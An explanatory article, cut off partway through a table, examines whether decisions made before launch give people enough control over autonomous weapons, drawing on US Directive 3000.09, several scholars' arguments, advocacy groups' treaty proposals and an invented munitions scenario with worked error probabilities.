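# Human control of autonomous weapons after launch, and emergency waivers of weapons review

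## What an autonomous weapon decides, and when people decide

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on the subject, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed such weapons since the early 1980s, for example on ships as a defence against incoming missiles. People design, test, approve and switch on these weapons, but nobody chooses each target they hit. The dispute is whether those earlier decisions amount to control over the later strikes. It has intensified as software trained on examples has started to replace rules written by engineers. In the United States, a second dispute depends on the first, because a senior official can, in an emergency, waive the special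 review that some of these weapons must pass.

### Three kinds of weapon

Much of the debate uses terms from Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons. The current text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from early June to issue an update. No update seems to have come out by early December, so the 2023 definitions still stand.

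A **semi-autonomous weapon system** engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) likens these to today's precision-guided weapons. He gave Schneider the example of a missile that homes in on radars. A pilot who believes that an enemy radar is a legitimate target launches the missile, which flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, with no one supervising or controlling it. The missile still counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the radar. Crews use tactics and procedures to make it likely that the chosen radar is the only one in the seeker's view when it switches on.

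An **autonomous weapon system** does not need a person to pick out a particular target beforehand. The Israeli-made Harpy, for example, is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a radar to dive on. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) puts Harpy-class munitions among the systems with autonomous functions that armed forces have fielded for decades.

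An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon** attacks targets without waiting for a person's approval, but a person watches it and can stop it. One example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships. If more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that targets and fires at them. The Department of Defense's definition also requires that the operator be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

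The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes semi-autonomous weapons as having a human "in the loop", supervised ones "on the loop" and autonomous ones "out of the loop". Other writers sort the same weapons differently. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classifies Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome as out of the loop because a person monitors and reacts so much more slowly than the machine. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US scheme depends mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. A radar-seeking missile and a Harpy can therefore attack the same radar but fall into different categories.

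Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends heavily on what counts as selecting a target. The Department of Defense allows an operator to select a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class or type of target, even a single model of tank. The same munition is therefore semi-autonomous when an operator sends it after a particular column of tanks, but autonomous when the operator sends it after any tank in a valley.

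All three kinds are in service in 2026, though it is unclear how autonomous the newest systems are. Semi-autonomous guided missiles are common, and older defensive systems such as Phalanx, the US Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot can select and engage targets under defined conditions. Elliot Winter, in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, describes a newer system, the Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026 to counter drones. He writes that it detects and tracks drones and aims firearms at them automatically. Aiming alone would not make it autonomous if a marine still decides when to fire.

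Learned targeting has come closest to the full sequence in the war in Ukraine. Horowitz described Ukrainian drones that can continue to a target on their own if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre. Russia's Lancet loitering munition reportedly has AI-based autonomous targeting, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). The evidence on Russia's V2U drone is inconsistent even within a single source. In *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the weapon itself and that the V2U comes nearest, but a few pages later they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The cautious reading is that the V2U carries out much of the sequence on its own, though no outsider has shown how reliably.

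Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, knows of no reports that the United States has deployed offensive fully autonomous weapons, and of no direct official statement that it has not. However, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a Pentagon official as saying in June 2026 that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Taken literally, that seems inconsistent with the use of Phalanx, so the official presumably meant newer AI tools. The article also describes a revised US targeting doctrine, approved in April, which foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.

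### From design to strike

CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, defines an engagement as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack on the intended target. Soldiers call this sequence a "kill chain". To show where people are involved, it has to include steps taken long before the weapon reaches the battlefield.

1. *Design and training.* Engineers settle what the weapon can sense and what it may attack. If part of it learns from data, they also choose the data.
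2. *Testing.* The Department of Defense requires realistic trials, against opponents who adapt, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior".
3. *Approval to field.* An institution decides that a type of weapon may enter operational use. Lawyers check that forces can use it lawfully. In the United States some autonomous weapons also need the agreement of three top defence officials at this point, the senior review that an emergency waiver removes.
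4. *Launch decision.* A commander or operator activates the weapon for one mission, and so fixes the place, the time and the purpose. US commanders must use it in a manner consistent with its testing and approval.
5. *Search.* The weapon's sensors sweep the area.
6. *Target selection.* The software, or a person, identifies a particular object as the thing to attack.
7. *Strike.*

With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person does the sixth step, often before launch. With an autonomous weapon, software does the last three steps, and supervision means that a person can intervene while it does so. US policy in principle requires no more than this. According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires broad human involvement in how, when, where and why forces use the weapon, but not manual control.

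The list simplifies what happens in practice. Software changes after approval, and target selection may happen outside the weapon. Bondar and Mande want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the headquarters software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets, because that software may soon select and engage targets without a person, whatever munition it sends.

### Two gaps

Human judgement goes into the first four steps, and it can go stale in two places.

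The long gap, between approval to field a weapon and its use, can last months or years. The officials who approved the weapon had test results, but by the time it is used the enemy may have changed its camouflage, the war may have moved to a different country, or a contractor may have altered the code. Department of Defense rules require reviewers to verify before fielding that monitoring is in place to catch changes in the operating environment, the data inputs and how the weapon is used. If the system changes, including through machine learning, it must be tested again.

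Whether programmes do the monitoring is less clear. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials building ten military AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The sample is small, at ten projects out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage and not all were weapons, but officials should still know whether their projects will be monitored.

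Americans for Responsible Innovation go further and argue that once a system is in the field, the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed. That seems right for sensors and the layout of an operator's screen. It is too strong for software, because the Department of Defense requires that operators' systems can be reprogrammed quickly when unintended behaviour turns up.

The short gap is the minutes or hours between the launch decision and the strike. The commander's knowledge is recent, but it concerns particular things that can move. The radar in Horowitz's example may turn out to be on top of a school. In Tan's example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for single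 tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Tan thinks that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgement that began with the original target. The mission would have changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous in flight without anyone deciding that it should.

The Department of Defense addresses the short gap by requiring the weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intent, and otherwise to stop or request more input. In April 2026, the chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons proposed something similar, with a defined perimeter and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. Supporters of "meaningful human control" especially emphasize the ability to deactivate it. Restricting time and area limits how outdated the commander's information can become, but it provides no warning when a bus drives into the area.

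Fixing one gap does not fix the other, since new tests would not help with the bus and a one-hour limit would not correct software trained only on summer pictures.

### Learned and programmed recognition

Horowitz contrasts older systems, which run on what he calls "good old-fashioned AI", with what has become possible since, and the difference matters for both gaps.

Older autonomous weapons, such as Iron Dome, use rules that engineers wrote. When Iron Dome's radar detects an object, the system uses information such as its direction and speed to determine whether it is a viable target. Someone with the code can work out before any launch which combinations of speed and heading will pass, though the rule may be a bad one and the radar may misread.

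A learned recogniser is built differently. Developers collect a large set of labelled pictures of tanks and other things, and a training procedure adjusts the recogniser's internal values, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels well. Horowitz described how a loitering munition could use one. It flies to an area, turns on its seeker and runs one image after another through the classifier until one is classified as a Russian tank, then destroys the target. He calls such an algorithm deterministic, which is right in the sense that the same image always gives the same result. The difficulty is that no engineer wrote the criterion, and nobody can read it off the internal values as a list of features. Testers can show the recogniser many thousands of pictures and record which ones it accepts. But the possible battlefield pictures are endless (mud, netting, a tractor with its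 loader raised, a hull half behind a wall), so nobody can list in advance everything it will accept.

The recogniser usually outputs a score, say between 0 and 1, for how strongly the image matches what it was trained to treat as a tank. A score of 0.95 does not by itself mean a 95% chance that the object is a tank. Someone has to set a threshold, the score above which the munition treats the object as a target. A low threshold lets fewer tanks escape but puts more tractors at risk, and a high one does the reverse. If some other objects score as high as some tanks, no threshold avoids both errors.

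Choosing the threshold therefore means choosing how many wrong strikes to accept in order to make the right ones. The Department of Defense's definition of failure says that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and that it does not mean never engaging. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. Somebody has to turn "acceptable" into a number, and that can happen in the first or second step of the sequence, long before a commander knows where the weapon will go.

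### An invented mission

The arguments about control are easier to test on a single case. The following one is invented, numbers included, and describes no real weapon.

A commander sends a group of munitions to search a few square kilometres for armoured vehicles for an hour. They carry a learned recogniser with its threshold already set, and they strike whatever it identifies as an enemy vehicle. It recognises each enemy vehicle with probability 0.9 and mistakes each civilian vehicle for an enemy one with probability 0.02.

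Under the US definitions these are autonomous weapons, because the order names a class of vehicle and not a particular formation. Both probabilities are per vehicle, so they don't indicate how many enemy vehicles, or how many vans, buses and tractors, are in the area during that hour. The commander has some estimate of the traffic at launch, but it can become wrong within minutes. The 0.9 and the 0.02 come from tests done before the weapons were approved for fielding, and they hold on the day only if the vehicles, weather and ground are similar enough to those in the tests.

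## The view that judgement before launch is enough

The commander in the invented mission decides nothing once the munitions are in the air. Many officials, lawyers and philosophers find this acceptable. They argue that people supplied all the human judgement the strikes need when they chose what the munitions would look for, where, for how long and at what threshold. The US government is the most influential holder of this view and has kept to it despite opposition from a large majority of states. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) describes a conference in Geneva in November 2026 at which nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt binding rules quickly. Arms-producing states, including the United States, Israel and Russia, objected. Because the talks need everyone's agreement, the delegates settled for two more years of work on proposals that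 may end up optional.

### "Judgment" and not "control"

The US standard is one sentence in the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This sentence covers design, while other rules govern how commanders use that judgement. The directive also requires testing, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" in the weapons' behaviour, so the standard relies on testing from the start.

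In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the US delegation told the United Nations expert group that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human judgement varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a single weapon. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can hit incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a gunner working by hand, so the delegation thought it appropriate for people to do less there. It gave these examples but no measure of when the level of human judgement would be too low.

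The delegation preferred "judgment" to "control" mainly because a person can have much of one and little of the other. An operator who controls every part of a weapon exercises almost no judgement if he just presses a button by reflex whenever the system recommends a strike. Automating routine tasks, on the other hand, can give an operator time to understand the wider situation. Taking control away from a person can even serve what the person wants. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft when it is about to fly into the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

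The button-pressing case has a real counterpart. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani describe Israeli operators in Gaza who spent about twenty seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender. They use this as evidence against the US position, because a flexible standard can become a formality when operators have so many targets to review. It is equally strong evidence against the idea that a person at the final step guarantees control.

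The philosopher Jovana Davidovic explains in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022) how developers can also weaken the final human check without meaning to. They test a targeting system together with its operators. Suppose the operators keep rejecting correct identifications whenever the target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. The developers change what the screen shows until the operators accept the identifications. Accuracy improves and a person still confirms each strike, but the developers have adjusted the whole setup to get that confirmation.

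These cases show that a person overseeing a weapon after launch may add little, but a separate argument is needed to show that human judgement before launch is enough.

US officials also object that "control" matters only so far as it helps attackers comply with the law of war, so requiring it would turn a means into an end. That law requires attackers to distinguish military objects from civilian ones, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The United States (2019) has argued that it already provides a comprehensive framework for autonomy in weapons. Mako and Al-Thani report that in March 2026 the US delegation rejected the words "human control" outright and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Horowitz gives the more practical reason that the phrase "meaningful human control" implies more supervision than many precision-guided weapons in service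 get, let alone unguided ones.

Heather Roff, who developed that phrase with Richard Moyes of the British disarmament group Article 36, replies that it never implied any such thing. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, she writes that it refers to processes and rules that people create, not to physical control of a weapon, and that the American term means essentially the same thing. The dispute would be mostly about wording if everyone used the phrase in her sense, but not everyone does. Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, quotes Human Rights Watch demanding human control over individual attacks and arguing that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee it.

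### What the standard does not require

Kelley Sayler explains in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the US judgement standard requires a person to assess the operational environment, determine that the use will be careful and lawful, and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own. People often take the standard to mean that someone must approve each strike, but the directive supports Sayler's reading because it applies the standard to autonomous weapons too. If judgement meant choosing each target, no autonomous weapon could meet the standard, and a special review for approving them would have no purpose.

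Horowitz confirms that the directive deliberately omits the words "human in the loop". Officials still use them. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told reporters, in the story that NDTV carried, that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Horowitz thinks officials who say this are confusing authorising the mission, which a person always does, with approving each shot, which nobody has to do. He names one exception, nuclear weapons, for which the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promises a human in the loop.

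Mako and Al-Thani read the standard more strictly, as obliging commanders and operators to keep the ability to intervene and override when necessary. Horowitz's reading is more reliable, because his office rewrote the directive and he describes a missile that nobody can overrule after launch as consistent with it. Commanders also do not have to know the targets in advance, and the commander in the invented mission does not. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, among the uses of autonomy, engaging specific targets that the commander did not know of when the weapon was activated.

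Sayler was writing about a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons may prove critical to national defence, but objected that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power them. Someone can thus accept judgement before launch in principle and still reject a particular weapon, because the principle depends on the weapon doing what people expect of it.

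### People wrote the software

*Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), makes the boldest claim for decisions made before launch. The post does not represent the position of the ICRC, which has called for a ban on the use of autonomous weapons against people.

The argument starts from the computer inside the weapon, which runs instructions that people wrote. Those instructions determine when the weapon attacks and how it responds to changes around it. A computer cannot make decisions in the human sense, so people have not handed any decision over to it. A person specifies a decision process in advance and the machine executes it, whereas a person using a manual weapon decides during the attack. The software is therefore a means by which people exercise control, whether or not anyone is watching.

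The post draws a fairly demanding conclusion from this, that meaningful control means whatever human and technical measures are necessary to make the operation follow the commander's intent and the law. That will require a person in the loop only in some circumstances, but forces may rely on an autonomous function only so far as they can show that it meets those constraints. Some people oppose autonomous weapons for other reasons, such as the belief that these weapons offend human dignity or make it politically easier to go to war. On the post's account, these reasons might justify a separate rule on human involvement, but they don't belong in the argument about control.

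All this assumes that the software carries out what people decided, an assumption the author acknowledges with the words "barring malfunctions". People wrote Iron Dome's rule, so it is easy to conclude that they decided it. That conclusion is much harder to reach for a learned recogniser, whose criterion no engineer wrote. If a munition mistakes a tractor for a tank, the software hasn't malfunctioned in any ordinary sense, since every instruction ran as written.

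A reader of the post raised a version of this problem, asking how programmers could control what a machine has yet to learn. The author replied that developers would have to constrain the range of behaviour a weapon could learn and validate the result as they would any other program. He left open whether lawyers must review the weapon each time it learns something significant or should review the learning process itself. The argument holds up under those conditions, but it then depends almost entirely on the validation and very little on the fact that people wrote the code.

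### Missiles already fly beyond recall

Roff observes that nobody has ever had physical control of a weapon after releasing it, from slings and longbows to nuclear weapons. Wood makes the same point with anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and fire-and-forget missiles. If control had to be direct and simultaneous, all of these weapons would be inherently suspect, but hardly anyone thinks they are, and the law does not treat them that way. The United States points out that weapons treaties have never set general standards for the systems people use to control weapons.

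Homing weapons are a closer comparison because they also sense and steer. The US delegation described Hellfire and Javelin missiles, which home in on a target that an operator has identified. It also described the anti-radar missile HARM and the SMArt 155 artillery shell, which are programmed to sense a category of target and guide themselves to it. The delegation argued that weapons with such sensors and programming carry out the user's intention better than weapons without them, and denied that anyone who fires a homing weapon delegates a decision to a machine.

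Horowitz extends the series one step at a time, beginning with the AIM-120, an air-to-air missile already in service. A commander authorises the use of force, a pilot launches the missile, and the missile finds its target. He then supposes that jamming has cut all communications and that the missile uses an algorithm to recognise aircraft in images. The commander and pilot still make the same decisions, and only the seeker is more capable. Next he imagines an uncrewed combat aircraft ordered to attack enemy bombers in a war zone. The commander who authorised the mission would still be accountable for it. Horowitz admits that an autonomous tank would be harder, because it could meet so many kinds of circumstance and target. His rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to see such weapons working without any loss of accountability.

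Davidovic supplies the moral premise that the series needs. In one case, an operator targets a person because he wears the enemy's uniform, carries a rocket launcher and approaches a friendly base through known enemy territory. In another, the operator activates a base defence system that engages anyone who meets the same description. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between the cases, provided that the data are equally good. She thinks a person should confirm each target if that works better, but doubts that there is a moral reason to add one if the system works as well alone.

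The comparison depends on the munitions being "equally good." Anti-radar weapons have an advantage over weapons that find targets by camera, because they look for signals that civilian objects generally do not emit. Only testing can show whether the munitions in the invented mission make as few mistakes as an older weapon or a human observer would.

The time between launch and strike also matters, and it may be a minute for a missile and an hour for a munition that searches for a target. The US delegation itself accepted that a strike on an authorised target can count as unintended if the situation changes first, for instance if the two sides agree a ceasefire. The law also requires attackers to call off an attack that has become unlawful, and critics think the comparison with missiles fails on this point.

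### Wood's case for weapons without oversight

Wood defends weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch. He accepts that forces may use them only under meaningful human control, and argues that they can meet this condition.

He first rejects the demand for control over each "individual attack", which he calls a "ban in disguise". It would rule out anti-missile systems that few people object to. It could also rule out ordinary munitions that scatter several warheads, since each warhead might count as an attack and nobody can foresee the exact conditions when the warheads separate. He adds that in law an "attack" can be a larger concerted effort.

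1. A machine executes processes and does not decide anything. What it does follows from choices that people made.
2. A person controls a tool if she understands it well enough to foresee, within reason, what it will do, and can set limits that narrow what it might do.
3. People can satisfy both conditions before launch.
4. An unwanted result does not prove a lack of control, since any weapon can produce one.
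5. So a weapon that nobody can influence in flight can still be under meaningful human control.

In making this argument, Wood assumes that operators are competent and that states and companies act in good faith, which includes making a reasonable effort to check that their weapons are lawful. He excludes weapons that learn in the field, because people would no longer have ultimate control over the program.

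The third premise is the practical one. Some limits are physical. A weapon with a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Other limits come from the commander's orders. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibration, and can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A responsible commander would keep it away from construction sites, and might send it into farmland only at night, when enemy tanks could still be out but farmers very probably would not be.

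The invented mission shows how much such a limit can achieve. Suppose that 200 civilian vehicles pass through the area in an hour by day, and ten by night. With an error probability of 0.02 for each vehicle, the commander should expect four wrong strikes by day and 0.2 by night, a twentyfold reduction with the same munitions. But the error probability may be different at night, when camera images look quite different. Wood's weapon avoids this problem because it uses radar, sound and vibration, which darkness does not affect. With a visual recogniser, the commander would not know the error rate at night unless someone had tested it then.

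Commanders can also adjust how the weapon identifies its targets. Wood suggests requiring several sensors to agree, switching off a sensor that works poorly on the terrain (tanks on soft ground may cause little vibration), setting confidence thresholds and uploading lists of markings that identify what the weapon must not strike. Requiring agreement helps most when the sensors make errors for different reasons. If two sensors each had a 0.02 probability of misidentifying a civilian vehicle, and their errors were independent, the probability that both would misidentify it would be 0.0004. But a bulldozer is heavy and loud, so radar, sound and vibration sensors would tend to misidentify it together. Wood therefore suggests adding a camera where tanks and bulldozers mix.

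All these choices belong to what he calls, following Sean Welsh, the "policy loop", in which people set the weapon's rules. The weapon then applies those rules in the "firing loop", which can run without people.

Wood supports the fourth premise with the example of a grenade. A soldier throws it into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside. If a civilian dies, we still think the soldier controlled the grenade, though not every outcome. Wood says the same of a commander who takes precautions but whose anti-tank weapon hits a bulldozer.

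Wood calls such weapons "will-extending" and contrasts them with "will-offloading" systems. His main example of the latter is software that recommends targets. Someone who plans an autonomous strike has to think through the whole engagement before launch. Someone who receives a recommendation becomes involved only after the software has framed the decision, and may come to defer to it. A weapon with no human oversight in flight can therefore leave more of the decision to people than a system in which a person approves every strike. Wood does not claim that all recommendation software has this effect, since design and training make a difference.

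Wood's use of the word "control" has a weakness. He says that a man who fires blindly into the air still has control of his weapon and is exercising it with gross negligence. Control in that sense is enough to assign blame, but a person can have it and still hit anything at all. His second premise requires reasonable foresight of what the weapon will do, and only this stronger kind of control would reassure a civilian in the target area. His conclusion is worth having only in the stronger sense, which requires a weapon that behaves as its operators expect. Wood partly concedes the point. If opaque AI made a weapon unpredictable, he would not call that a lack of control, but he thinks that using it might break the rule that attackers must distinguish military from civilian targets. He adds that he is answering the charge that such weapons escape control, not necessarily recommending them.

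### Command without control

An officer who orders a company to take a hill does not control each soldier's movements, yet she answers for the operation. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) builds on this distinction between command and control. In the Australian doctrine it cites, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, while control is the narrower task of seeing that others carry out orders. Many Western armies also say they follow "mission command", in which the commander states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry out the mission.

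The United States takes a similar view of machines. A commander must make the legal judgements about targets and civilian harm before using an autonomous weapon. Machines are not "intervening moral agents", so responsibility for what follows stays with the commander and the operators.

S. Kate Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, turned the idea into a procedure. Some autonomous systems, such as missile defences, act too fast for a person to follow, while others, such as an uncrewed vessel that spends weeks crossing an ocean, act so slowly that attention drifts. Because people cannot deliberate carefully at machine speed, she proposes that they do so beforehand and record the result in an "advance control directive". She models this on the advance care directive, in which patients set down which treatments to give or withhold if they can no longer decide for themselves.

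Most of the effort goes into preparation. The commander works with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and people with operational experience. They run the system through many scenarios in a digital model of the battlefield, slowing down the fast ones and speeding up the slow ones until a person can follow each choice. They use the results to decide what the system may do and what conditions trigger each action.

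The commander then signs the directive. Devitt suggests that it describe the system and its vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather it can cope with, the missions it may undertake, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It should also divide responsibility between the manufacturer, for the functions it designed, and the commander, for the behaviour he authorised. Finally, it should cover safety procedures, plans for recovering damaged equipment, and record-keeping.

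During the mission, the system compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and takes only the actions that the commander has authorised. It keeps a log and sends it to the commander when communications return, so that investigators can check the log against the directive. The officer who signs the directive needs an intimate knowledge of the system. More senior officers need a summary of its main decision points, and the higher commander generally accepts ultimate responsibility for deploying it.

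For the invented mission, a directive might allow strikes on armoured vehicles in one area, for one hour, in clear daylight, at a threshold that the commander chose after seeing the simulated errors. It might also require the munitions to break off if visibility dropped or they detected more traffic than the planners had assumed. The commander would at least know about the 0.02 before launching.

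Devitt acknowledges a weakness in her model. Advance care directives often fail to change the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition shifts quickly and no conversation can cover every possible change. War is at least as hard to predict. She replies that planners can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine will not reconsider the agreement. She also holds that a directive, like medical consent, is valid only if it is properly informed, so a commander who received only part of the relevant facts did not properly authorise what followed. She does not promote any particular use of autonomous weapons, but argues that if such a weapon is justified in some case, its commander ought to have a directive for it.

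Hepworth and colleagues use the same phrase for something looser. They would give the machine the commander's intent and let it find the method, and it could even split up its task and delegate the parts to other machines. They argue that constant control needs a communication link that an enemy can jam, and that it loses the speed that makes autonomy attractive. They aim to shape the machine's choices with constraints and preferences, and do not expect to predict everything it will do.

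Hepworth and colleagues give the example of an uncrewed vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed and to report back, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves partway along. Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is. A weapon that behaved the same way would exceed a limit without reaching anyone for approval, which would break the Department of Defense's rule on stopping or seeking input. Devitt's fixed permissions are safer for weapons, but a weapon bound by them cannot adapt when its planners have overlooked something.

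Command over people also relies on subordinates' own understanding. A soldier ordered to attack a tank column who finds a row of buses will normally hold fire, because he understands the purpose of the order and the law behind it. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not carry over to machines. A commander can only have confidence in a machine, based on how it has performed. Roff thinks the real dispute about autonomous weapons is over which tasks a commander may delegate in this way.

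Under Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility, a person is not responsible for an outcome she could not have foreseen, so the argument from command depends on how the weapon performs. If the munitions behave as anticipated in the directive, the commander answers for every strike, including the mistaken ones whose likelihood she accepted. If they behave in a way nobody anticipated, she may not be to blame for the result, unless she ought to have known that the weapon was unpredictable. If she is not to blame, the argument would fail to secure even accountability.

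## The view that control must continue after launch

Critics of autonomous weapons say that the commander in the invented mission does not control the strikes, even if the munitions perform exactly as their tests predicted. She approved a class of target in one area for one hour, and she cannot know which vehicles will be there when a munition dives. On this view, people must be able to reconsider an attack for as long as the weapon is searching, or confine the weapon so tightly that nothing important can change.

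### Meaningful human control

The British group Article 36 did the most to popularize the phrase "meaningful human control." Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with a series of papers arguing that international law should require such control over individual attacks. They think the phrase caught on partly because it is ambiguous. Governments that disagree about how much control people should have can all use it, and they can discuss that question without first settling what counts as autonomy.

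Roff and Moyes made the phrase "meaningful human control" more specific in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for diplomats in Geneva. They started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a fire button when a computer prompts him, without understanding the situation, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. Two years later, the US delegation used nearly the same button example to argue against the word "control".

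Roff and Moyes derived four conditions. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must have accurate information about the purpose of the attack, the weapon and the surroundings. A person must act while that information is still relevant and be able to intervene in time. Identifiable people must answer for what they did or failed to do.

The condition on intervention is looser than it sounds, because Roff and Moyes allow another system or process to intervene when a weapon is too fast for a person. But they strictly require a person to make a legal judgement about each attack, at the level of the unit doing the fighting. A general who approved the campaign cannot make that judgement for the unit, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order. Roff has since written that the American standard means essentially the same thing as meaningful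 human control, but Directive 3000.09 contains no such rule.

For Amoroso and Tamburrini, control means that a human acts as a fail-safe who keeps a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, as someone who can be held accountable, and as the moral agent who makes life-and-death decisions. How much control this requires varies. Governments have hardly challenged Iron Dome, which attacks incoming projectiles. The Harpy NG, a version of the radar-hunting munition, can search for up to nine hours, during which civilians may enter the area. Amoroso and Tamburrini would therefore require a high level of human control over target selection by default, and let states agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control, whereas the US standard lets each government decide what is "appropriate".

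The main organisations that want new law now ask for more specific rules. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would limit the targets, duration, area and number of strikes of all other autonomous weapons and keep them away from civilians. It would also require a supervisor who can switch the weapon off or, where that is impossible, a mechanism for the weapon to destroy or disable itself.

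Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) supports similar limits and the ability to deactivate the weapon, and adds that only a human should be able to change its targets and mission. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The coalition's *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, which requires users to understand how the weapon functions.

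None of these lists requires a person to approve every strike. Wood's complaint that the critics want a "ban in disguise" was about the older demand for control over each attack. It is a weaker objection to the current proposals, which would allow a ship's gun to fire at missiles under human supervision.

### Approving a class of target

An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches what the ICRC calls a generalised target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object triggers a strike, or exactly when and where it happens. Davidovic's moral defence of striking targets by description assumes that the weapon's data are as good as a person's. The critics' best answer is that the weapon's data are seldom as good, because a person facing a particular man can notice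 things the description leaves out.

The ICRC gives several examples. A soldier laying down his rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one raising it to fire. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps his legal protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as he takes part in the hostilities. A civilian vehicle that carries troops to the front is a lawful target only while the army is using it that way. Designers can't put every such case into a target profile, since the cases depend on people's intentions or on recent events.

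This argument is very strong when the targets are people, fairly strong when they are ordinary trucks or buildings, and weaker when they are tanks. The ICRC itself says that tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives "by nature", so their status rarely changes between launch and strike. In the invented mission, the enemy vehicles will still be lawful targets at the end of the hour, but the number of them, and of everything else on the road, may have changed.

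### The same munitions on a changed road

Suppose the commander follows Wood's advice and launches at night, when she expects two enemy vehicles and ten civilian ones in the area. As before, the weapon has a 0.9 probability of recognising an enemy vehicle and a 0.02 probability of mistaking a civilian vehicle for an enemy one. Soon after launch, a nearby town starts to evacuate. One enemy vehicle drives off and 90 more civilian vehicles arrive.

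| | Expected at launch | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy vehicles | 2 | 1 |
| Civilian vehicles | 10 | 100 |
| Expected correct identifications | 1.8 | 0.9 |
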